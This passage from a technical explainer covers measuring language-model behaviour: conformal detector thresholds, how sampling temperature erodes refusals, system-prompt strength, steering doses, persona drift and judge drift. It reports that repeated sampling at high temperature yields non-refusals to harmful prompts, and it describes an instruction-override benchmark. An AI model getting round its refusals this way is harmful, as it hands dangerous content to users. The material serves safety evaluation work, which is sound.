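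| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the budget, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the unwanted emails. The method guarantees a limit on one kind of error but not on the other. It cannot make the classifier more sensitive, so the researchers would reject GPT-4o's single-answer scores for this budget.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples of held-out texts. An unlucky sample, especially a small one, can produce a threshold whose false-positive rate exceeds the budget. With 100 held-out emails, BERT's false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

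Some methods give a stronger guarantee. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) includes a certified threshold with a statistical error level of 10%, so at most one sample in ten should lead to a threshold that exceeds the budget. It compares this with setting the threshold equal to the budget, which works only if the scores are exactly calibrated.

### When the traffic changes

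The conformal guarantee no longer holds if new harmless texts differ from the held-out ones. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for BERT on legitimate emails from one collection, aiming for 1% false positives, and got 2.1% on another. If a new kind of text replaces a tenth of the harmless traffic, the limit on false positives rises from 1% to 11%, because the classifier might flag all of the new texts.

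The false-positive rate can change much more when a detector moves from test prompts to real users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) studied detectors that look for signs of misuse inside a language model. The researchers set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. For one detector, the false-positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The thresholds came from only 200 prompts, but chance alone would rarely have pushed the rate above about 9%. When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the rate on other prompts from the same source was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

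Developers can watch for a shift by tracking how many texts the system flags, but a rise could mean more harmful requests or more false alarms. People have to label a fresh sample of traffic to tell which it is.

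## What does a sampling temperature mean in behavior?

Sampling temperature changes the gap in probability between the most likely tokens and the rest, so its effect depends on how large that gap was to begin with. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 can make an unlikely answer almost four times as common on one prompt and 19 times as common on another. Temperature also doesn't target a particular behavior, so the same increase can make refusals less common on harmful prompts and more common on harmless ones.

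### How temperature changes a preference

Dividing every logit by T also divides the difference between any two logits by T. When a model has only two options, that difference is the log-odds, so

log-odds at temperature T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T

The table shows the probability of the less likely option on two made-up prompts, one where the two options' logits differ by 3 and one where they differ by 6.

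| Temperature | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 4.7% |

In the simplest account of steering, a coefficient adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt, whereas temperature rescales them. With two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the less likely option's log-odds by 1.5 if they start at −3, and by 3 if they start at −6. A large enough steering push could make that option the more likely one, but raising the temperature can only bring its probability closer to 50%.

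An average refusal rate can hide the effect of temperature. Suppose half the prompts in a test set are harmful and a model refuses them 95.3% of the time, while the other half are harmless and it refuses them 4.7% of the time. At a temperature of 2, these rates become 81.8% and 18.2%. The average is still 50%, but the model distinguishes much less sharply between harmful and harmless prompts.

The rule for two options doesn't extend to a behavior that many different tokens can express. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and 100 others have 0.1% each. At a temperature of 2, the combined probability of the 100 unlikely tokens rises from 10% to 77%, although each is still much less likely than the first token. This is why text sampled at high temperatures can turn into nonsense.

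Most software limits the problem by discarding unlikely tokens before it samples. It may keep a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p). In the example, keeping only the 20 most likely tokens would lower the chance of sampling an unlikely one from 77% to 39%.

The effect of a temperature therefore depends heavily on the rule for discarding tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) first tried Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9. Their detector classed 70.5% of the responses as degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5, and nearly all of them at 2. When they switched to a method whose cutoff adapts to how spread out the probabilities are, the model stayed coherent at the same temperatures.

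### How consistent are refusals?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often a model changes its decision about whether to refuse when given the same prompt again. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label.

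| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts with differing labels by 18.5 percentage points in Llama but by only 6.4 in Qwen 3. This share also depends on the number of attempts, because a single differing label counts as a change. If every response had a 5% chance of departing from the usual label, about 23% of prompts would show a change in five attempts and 64% in twenty. Average agreement within a prompt changed much less, with the most common label covering 97.7% of responses at temperature 0 and 94.2% at 1.

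At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the changes there cannot come from sampling. Larsen attributes them partly to rounding differences in the hardware, which can alter the wording. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge also added some noise by giving different labels to identical responses.

The rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some responses may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. A developer who tracked only the compliance rate might conclude that a higher temperature had made the models safer, even though their decisions had become less consistent.

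Responses varied most on borderline requests. For prompts involving copyright, the most common label covered an average of 57% of the 20 responses across all temperatures, compared with 99% for prompts about self-harm. An evaluator needs more samples at higher temperatures. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of five responses on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, but on 90.3% at temperature 1.

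### Refusals at a temperature of 2

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven models, using 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They recorded which prompts each model refused at temperature 0, then sampled ten responses to every prompt at each of three higher temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal. The table shows how many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals at temperature 0 remained coherent refusals at higher temperatures.

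| Test set | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| XSTest | 99.1% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the refusal rate by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered it by 5 to 7. If a refusal were a single choice between two options, dividing the log-odds by 2 would predict refusal rates of 94.9% on JailbreakBench and 89.0% on WildJailbreak at a temperature of 2. The prediction is too high for one benchmark and too low for the other. These errors are unsurprising because a refusal takes many tokens and the averages combine prompts with very different starting odds.

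Across all seven models, an average of 91.9% of refusals persisted at a temperature of 2. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, and the highest was 97.9%, for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. Some of this variation may come from the rules for discarding tokens, which differed between model families.

The rate per response also understates how often at least one of several responses is not a refusal. At a temperature of 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses. People who want a harmful answer can repeat a request, so developers should report the rate per prompt over several attempts as well as the rate per response.

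Howard and colleagues found that 43% of the responses sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2 departed from the original refusal within four tokens. About half of those still opened with a differently worded refusal.

Their method, refusal-gated decoding, therefore begins every response at temperature 0 and compares the opening with a list of known refusals. If the opening keeps matching, the software completes the refusal and returns it. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3% and made responses to other prompts only 2% to 4% slower.

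The method lets a developer choose a temperature to vary the wording with much less effect on refusals. But it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, and it adds no protection where the model would have complied at temperature 0.

### Entropy and diversity as units

Developers usually raise the temperature to get more varied output, so they could specify the variety they want instead of a temperature. One measure of variety is entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of the outcome that occurs. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when four outcomes are equally likely.

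For a single choice, setting the entropy instead of the temperature solves the problem of unequal gaps. An entropy of 0.19 nats corresponds to a temperature of 1 on the prompt with a gap of 3 and a temperature of 2 on the prompt with a gap of 6. The less likely option would then have a probability of 4.7% on both prompts.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single choice. How fast the entropy rises depends on how much the logits vary, so equal steps in temperature can raise it by very different amounts. They also show that temperature reaches a given entropy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the choice's original distribution.

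Another measure is the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. One divided by this probability gives the effective number of responses, which is 4 when four responses are equally likely. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove that changing the temperature can produce only a limited range of effective numbers. If temperature is applied to whole responses, raising it increases the effective number from the number of responses tied for most likely, usually one, toward the number of possible responses.

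In one example, a model has four possible responses, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% at a temperature of 1. The effective number of responses is 1.2 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9 at 1, and 3.0 at 2. It approaches 4 as the temperature increases but never reaches it, so a request for an effective number of 5 would be impossible to meet, like a request above the top of a calibration map.

In practice, software applies temperature to one token at a time, so raising it can reduce the diversity of responses. Skobelev and colleagues describe a model that stops immediately 40% of the time and otherwise continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. The effective number of responses falls from 6.1 at a temperature of 1 to 4.9 at a temperature of 2, because the model becomes more likely to stop immediately. Mattei and Loureiro found that entropy also fell in another toy model, but only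 by about 2%, and they leave open how much the effect matters in real models.

Entropy at a fixed temperature can also change with the length of the text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models with up to about 70 billion parameters continue encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. The entropy of each new token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the models' average loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. These were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and made it too low in the largest models.

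Errors also have more chances to occur in a long response. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) includes a theorem that temperature trades validity against diversity at every step where the text could branch, and that the losses accumulate. In the paper's illustration, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct generated random numbers, and the trade-off was worse for longer sequences. If a temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being invalid, a 10-token answer is fully valid about 90% of the time and a 100-token answer only about 37%.

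Mattei and Loureiro report that a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between temperature and the creativity of a text, despite temperature's longstanding reputation as a control for creativity. Temperature does not reliably control even variety, which is at best one part of creativity.

### Equal diversity, different output

A model can have exactly the diversity a developer wants and still produce the wrong outputs. Skobelev and colleagues illustrate this with six possible outcomes:

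| Outcome | Model at temperature 1 | Model at temperature 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 39% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| E | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| F | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The middle column is calculated from their example. A temperature of about 1.5 matches the target's diversity but gives outcome F a probability of 5% instead of 30%. No temperature could fix this, because F is the model's least likely outcome and temperature never changes how the outcomes rank by probability.

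Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found a mismatch of this kind in a real model. They gave OLMo-1B the first three tokens of passages from its training data and had it generate the next two. The output was less varied than the real continuations. By their entropy measure, the model produced the equivalent of 297 distinguishable continuations at a temperature of 1, compared with 339 in the training data.

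A temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy to the level of the training data. But at that temperature, about 7% of the generated continuations fell outside the range of the real ones. The generated text was also harder for another language model to predict, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 nats, compared with 4.68 for the real text.

Wu and Farnia's own method generates many continuations and gives more weight to the underrepresented ones. Only about 2% of its output fell outside the range of the real continuations. They count its negative log-likelihood of 3.71 as an improvement, but a value so far below 4.68 means the text was more predictable than real text. By that measure, the output at a temperature of 1.9 was closer to the training data.

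The same temperature can also make one model's output too varied and another's too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues had four models write programs at a temperature of 1 and measured how similar each model's solutions to the same problem were. Relative to the similarity among accepted human solutions, the models' medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Solutions from both Qwen models were more varied than the human ones, while those from both Gemma models were less varied. The models' other default settings also differed, so temperature was not the only influence.

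Unlike temperature, further training can change which outcomes are likely. On questions from three opinion surveys, answers from three of the four models matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents' answers did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. These figures are medians, so the diversity of answers to individual questions could still be far from the human level.

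Diversity is a useful unit for measuring temperature's effect when the goal is variety, provided that the developer names the diversity measure, the prompts and the output length. A developer who wants the output to resemble a particular population has to compare the output's distribution directly with the population's.

### When there is no temperature to set

Many developers can no longer adjust the temperature of the models they use. Anthropic does not allow custom temperatures for Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward, and OpenAI does not allow them for GPT-5 models, at least when those models reason before answering. Evaluators cannot set these models to temperature 0 to reduce variation, so they have to estimate rates from repeated responses. These rates depend on both the model and the company's chosen sampling method.

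Many models still offer named effort levels, such as low, medium and high, which influence how much a model reasons before it answers. The names rank the levels but don't specify how much they differ. "High" may mean far more reasoning in one model than in another, and an update can change the amount without changing the name.

A developer can compare running costs by counting the tokens a model uses at each effort level, but more reasoning does not improve every behavior. For example, the guard model that Chegini and colleagues tested caught far fewer unsafe texts with reasoning than without it when the false-positive rate had to stay very low. To find out what an effort level does, a developer has to run the same prompts at every level and measure refusals, errors and any other behavior that matters.

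Named levels also restrict which amounts of a behavior a developer can request. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems at low effort and 90% at medium. A developer who needs only 80% has no setting in between. Sending a random half of the problems to each level would average 80%, but each user would still get either the 70% version or the 90% version.

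## How can the strength of a system prompt be measured?

A developer can measure a system prompt's strength by comparing a model's behavior with and without the prompt. The wording alone can at most be used to rank prompts from weaker to stronger, not to tell how far apart they are. Two paraphrases of one instruction can differ more in effect than two instructions written for different strengths. A measured strength applies to a particular point in a conversation, because a prompt's effect can fade as the conversation grows.

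### Intensity words have no fixed size

A 1959 survey cited in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) suggests that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" each multiply how intense an adjective seems to people by a roughly constant factor. If they worked the same way on language models, a developer could calculate the effect of adding "very" to an instruction.

Tabach studied how Claude Haiku 4.5 turns ten such words into numbers. The model was told that architects should spend, for example, "slightly more" or "somewhat more" time on innovation, and it chose the percentage of time. At temperature 0, the ten words produced only five distinct median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model read it as an instruction to be moderate.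 Tabach did not test a request without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's default answer to a request for more time.

The effect of a word also depended on the starting point. When the prompt stated that innovation currently took up 0% or 5% of the time, strong words gave answers about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. From 50%, the difference was 5 points, and from 75%, all ten words gave 80%. From 89%, the model changed the share in 28 of 30 runs with "drastically", typically raising it to about 91%, but in only 1 of 30 with the near-synonym "dramatically". The differences between words may vary in other models, since Tabach tested one model on one task.

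### Measuring the response to graded prompts

Researchers can write a series of graded prompts and measure the response to each. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for nine levels of each of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They combined adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely", then gave the models a 300-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. In 11 of the 12 models, which ranged from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4o, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80.

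A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise with the level, but not by how much. From the lowest level to the highest, the median score rose by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Over the eight steps between the nine levels, that is an average of 0.46 points per step in Flan-PaLM and 0.10 in Mistral.

The size of a step also depends on what else is in the prompt. When the researchers set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's median score went from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. When they set all five traits at once, it went only from 2.88 to 3.52. A developer who measures one instruction alone and then adds it to a long system prompt may therefore get a much smaller effect than the one measured.

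Prompts that specify traits with numbers instead of adjectives still need to be measured by their effect. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports correlations mostly above 0.85 between the trait values in a prompt and the model's questionnaire scores. For openness in Llama 3 8B, however, the correlation was 0.49 when the prompt described the trait only in general terms and 0.82 when it described the trait in detail. Even a high correlation does not show how much the score changes with the number, so raising the number from 40 to 80 need not double the trait.

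A developer can also measure a system prompt's strength by counting the statements in it. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) tests prompts with different numbers of statements expressing a persona. Adding statements generally increased the effect, but the effect leveled off early in the more sophisticated models. Equal increases in the count therefore don't produce equal increases in the effect, which is also true of the in-context examples in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

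The room left for improvement limits how much any wording of a prompt can help. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models choose 25 job interview questions from a bank of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US employment law. It tested four versions of the prompt: one with no instruction to obey the law, one with a general instruction of about 13 tokens, one with about 93 tokens that named the relevant laws, and one with about 1,700 tokens of legal text.

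Without an instruction, at most 6.6% of the questions the models chose were unlawful when they saw only details of the job. When a memo from the company or its insurer called for such questions, the share exceeded 40% in the least compliant models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The instructions had a large effect when the memo was present but little effect when the models saw only job details, so a developer who tested only the latter would have concluded that all the instructions were weak. The full legal text was about 18 times as long as the 93-token version but added little to its effect.

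A stricter prompt can also appear to work less well. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested whether models keep to a system prompt's rule when a user asks them to break it. They used three levels of prompt: the first stated only the rule, the second added clauses against attempts to override it, and the third also added a scripted refusal. Compliance rose at the second level and fell at the third. But at the third level, a response passed only if it also gave the scripted refusal, which made the test harder to pass. Compliance can be compared across levels only if the same criterion applies to all of them.

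Opposite prompts need separate measurements too. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of cues in the prompt as shifts in log-odds. In 44% of the triage dilemmas where a model had no initial preference, cues for one option had a significantly larger effect than cues for the other. A prompt for more caution and a prompt for less may therefore not cancel out.

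### When paraphrases differ more than levels

Suppose a developer writes three paraphrases of an instruction to be careful, adds "very" to each, and measures how often the model refuses. These numbers are made up.

| Paraphrase | Refusals with "careful" | Refusals with "very careful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 2 | 31% | 40% |
| 3 | 45% | 52% |

Adding "very" increases refusals by 6 to 9 percentage points in every paraphrase, so the order of the two levels is reliable. But changing the paraphrase can change refusals by more than 20 points. A developer who tried to strengthen the prompt by replacing the third paraphrase with the "very careful" version of the first would have cut refusals from 45% to 28%.

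Paraphrases of the same prompt can differ greatly or very little in their effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a study in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, could alter more than 70% of a model's answers. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two paraphrases kept a model's ratings of emotion within 0.06 of those from the original prompt, while changing the described personality from stable to neurotic shifted the ratings by 0.20 to 0.40. To know which case applies, researchers have to test several paraphrases of each level and compare the differences within levels with the differences between them.

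Emphasis can change a prompt's effect without changing its meaning. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that using letter case to emphasize selected words raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on two question-answering tests, but one of the casing schemes lowered it in nearly all the Llama and Qwen models. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had another task. Compliance returned to between 90% and 100% when the prompt emphasized the instruction and repeated it at the end. Several things changed at once, so the emphasis may not have caused the improvement.

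### Stating a prompt's strength as a steering dose

To gauge a prompt's strength, a developer can look for the steering coefficient that has the same measured effect. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) tried this with affective priming, which psychologists use to induce an emotional state by having people write about a past event. The prompt was a writing task, but the same comparison would work for a system prompt.

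Fan had Llama-3.1-8B play 100 personas based on real people. In one version, the model wrote about a time the persona felt grateful, or about a morning routine for comparison, and then answered questions on a 7-point scale. In the other, it skipped the writing and answered the questions while Fan's code added a steering vector built from people's own writing on the two topics. A second experiment was about lacking control instead of feeling grateful.

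Each experiment included a manipulation check, which measures the intended state by asking about it directly. The table shows the mean scores. In the second experiment, a lower score means a stronger effect.

| Condition | Gratitude | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about the control topic | 3.75 | 4.53 |
| Writing about the target topic | 4.85 | 3.90 |
| No writing, coefficient 0 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
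| No writing, coefficient 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| No writing, coefficient 2.5 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| No writing, coefficient 3.2 | 5.72 | 2.86 |
| No writing, coefficient 3.9 | 6.19 | 2.39 |

The effect on the manipulation check increased with the dose in both experiments. For gratitude, the lowest dose had a smaller effect than the writing task, and Fan estimated that a coefficient of about 2.7 (interval 2.5 to 2.8) would match the task's effect. For lack of control, even the lowest dose had a larger effect than the writing task, so no tested dose matched it.

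High doses also damaged the answers. At a coefficient of 3.9, only 72% of the gratitude responses and 77% of the lack-of-control responses contained a full set of readable answers. The means in the last row therefore leave out about a quarter of the responses.

The steering coefficient that matched the writing task on the manipulation check did not match it on the other measures. Fan also asked about a closely related state and a more distant one. The next table gives the coefficient that would produce the same score as the writing task and the one that would produce the same change from baseline. The baseline is the control topic for writing and coefficient 0 for steering. Apart from Fan's estimate of 2.7, the values are interpolated from the published means, and those below 1.8 are rough because Fan tested no coefficients between 0 and 1.8.

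| Measure | Coefficient for the same score | Coefficient for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (manipulation check) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Elevation, or feeling uplifted | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Empathic concern | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Sense of control (manipulation check) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 0.8 |
| Desire for predictability | None | None |

A developer who chose a coefficient of 2.7 to match the writing task's gratitude score would get an elevation score of about 4.8, compared with 3.7 from the writing task. The writing task also slightly increased the desire for predictability, but steering lowered it, so no coefficient reproduces that increase.

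The zero for fatigue comes from the change in procedure. Without any steering, skipping the writing task raised the fatigue score from 2.21 to 2.65, almost exactly the score after writing about a lack of control. Some of the fatigue questions referred to describing the event, which the model had not done. A fair comparison needs a baseline that is identical except that it has no steering, as Fan's was, and should match the change from that baseline.

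Prompts and steering vectors may also differ in where they act. Heyman and Vandeputte took responses a model had written under a steering prompt and compared its activations on that text with and without the prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. Two interventions could therefore have the same average flattery score but affect different parts of a response.

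An equivalence between a prompt and a steering coefficient holds only for the vector, model and measure used to find it. It is uninformative where the steering curve is flat, because many coefficients then match the prompt equally well.

### How a prompt's effect fades

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a system prompt keeps its effect. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54.

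With no further prompting, the mean score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. The fitted slope implies a drop of about 8 points between turns 4 and 8, then about 2.4 points every four turns. Extending the early decline in a straight line would have predicted a score of zero by about turn 18, so a developer who cares about behavior at turn 50 should measure the score at that turn.

The study can't show what share of the prompt's effect remained at the end, because it had no conversations without an ADHD prompt. A score of 7.6 could be far above an ordinary simulated student's score or no different from it. The topic may also have contributed to the decline if later parts of the conversation gave the student fewer occasions to mention symptoms.

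The type of question also matters. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona consistently when researchers asked about it directly, even though they showed less of it in open conversation. A questionnaire like the one Serapio-García and colleagues used could therefore miss the decline.

A statement of a prompt's strength should include the turn and the context. For example, a developer could report that, with the model version and the rest of the system prompt held fixed, a prompt raises refusals of a specified set of requests from 40% to 75% at turn 1, but only from 40% to 55% at turn 50. A claim that a prompt is as strong as a steering vector should include the same details. Liscio and colleagues saw steering fade over a conversation too, and a prompt and a vector that match at turn 1 may fade at different rates.

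Leins and colleagues also tested ways to slow the decline. In some conversations they reinserted the full persona or a two-sentence reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, whenever the score had drifted too far, a separate model wrote a new instruction aimed at the symptoms that had changed.

| Added during the conversation | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
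|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Targeted instruction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The targeted instruction had an advantage in this test because the model that wrote it was given the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. The instruction's target was the score at turn 4, so it would have preserved a persona that was wrong from the start.

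Each addition stayed in the model's context for only one reply, and its effect was brief. With the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four-turn intervals that contained a reinsertion and fell by an average of 5.2 points over those that did not, although the average fall includes the steep early drop. A developer who repeats a prompt on a schedule should therefore measure its effect just before each repetition, when it is likely to be weakest, and just after.

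## Can the behavior scale itself be trusted?

A behavior scale needs testing before anyone relies on it, because any control calibrated on it will have the same faults. If a judge counts ordinary politeness as flattery, a developer who requests a mean flattery score of 20 may get a model that scores exactly 20 but is only polite. Faults can come from the judge, the rubric, the question format or the model's self-reports. Methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and abilities, can detect some of these faults and put results from different prompts on one scale.

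### When judges disagree or change

Two judges can agree on most responses and still report different rates of a rare behavior. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe, then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label some of them again. The two judges agreed on 94% of these. But GPT-5.2 labeled 6.6% of GPT-4o mini's responses unsafe, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet labeled 9.7% unsafe. A developer who changed judges between two tests could mistake that difference for a loss of safety.

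*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that asking the same judge several times adds little when its errors are correlated, because it tends to repeat the same mistake. Rewriting the rubric can also fail. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most judges could not adapt to a changed definition of safety, and their accuracy fell sharply.

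Companies also update the models that serve as judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. Even the same version of a judge will change some of its top choices when it scores the same proposals twice, so the fourth column gives the change beyond that noise.

| Update | Change in mean score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Change beyond noise, in points | Main fault |
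|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 | Moved origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 | Lost resolution |

Qwen's scores mostly rose together, so a fitted correction can fix the average but not the scores of individual proposals. Gemma's average hardly changed, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were no longer informative, though it still wrote specific comments about each proposal.

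Each fault would distort a dose-response curve differently, even if the steered model itself were unchanged. A moved origin would raise or lower the whole curve. An update like Gemma's could make the curve steeper by lowering the low scores and raising the high ones. A loss of resolution would flatten it.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. The developer rejects the judge if its scores have collapsed onto one value, rescores old results if their order has changed, and applies a correction if only the scale's origin has moved. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly showed that the new judge was stricter but underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 check examples and 0.73 on the larger set. The judge's prompt needs the same care as its version. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates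 a silent policy change by telling the same judge model to choose the lower score in borderline cases.

### Rubric steps can be unequal

A judge's scores rank responses, but the steps between scores may differ in size. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a graded response model, which assumes that each score covers a range of an underlying continuous judgment. It estimates the boundaries between these ranges from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

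Suppose a judge scores flattery levels from 0 to 1 as 1, levels from 1 to 4 as 2, and levels from 4 to 5 as 3. If a steering vector raises flattery in equal steps from 0.5 to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the scores will be 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The plateau comes from the rubric, but a developer could easily mistake it for a limit of steering.

The share of responses that score at or above a chosen level doesn't treat the steps of the scale as equal. It also loses little information when most scores are extreme. In the multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, but most responses got a 1 or a 5. A graded model ranked the language models almost the same way as a simple safe-or-unsafe label did.

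### Multiple-choice answers and free text

Researchers can avoid judges by comparing the logits of two or more fixed answers, but steering may then affect the answer letters instead of the behavior. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors.

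With the original letters, steering shifted the log-likelihood difference between the intended answer and its alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. After each of five reassignments of the letters, steering still shifted the difference toward the old letter, by 3.00 to 4.13. Its effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so in some cases steering shifted the difference away from the intended answer. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. Tan and colleagues had also found that the answer's letter affected steerability, and reassigning the letters is a simple way to check for this effect.

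Even a real effect on multiple-choice answers may not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on A-or-B questions but no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made written answers more sycophantic. Hallucination increased in both formats. Raj also found that refusal did not transfer cleanly. Steering down lowered the free-text refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but steering up also lowered it slightly, to 2.51.

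Multiple-choice tests can still help choose a method. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that the ordinary difference-of-means vector did best on most datasets in both formats. Even if a test ranks methods correctly, it may poorly predict how much of the behavior a given coefficient will produce.

Free text also needs a separate coherence score at high coefficients, because a judge may count broken text as hallucination (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

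### Asking the model about itself

A developer could also ask a model to rate its own state, but asking may change the state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in ten-turn conversations. They trained probes for four states, such as wellbeing and focus, and compared the probes' readings with the models' own ratings of those states on a scale from 0 to 9.

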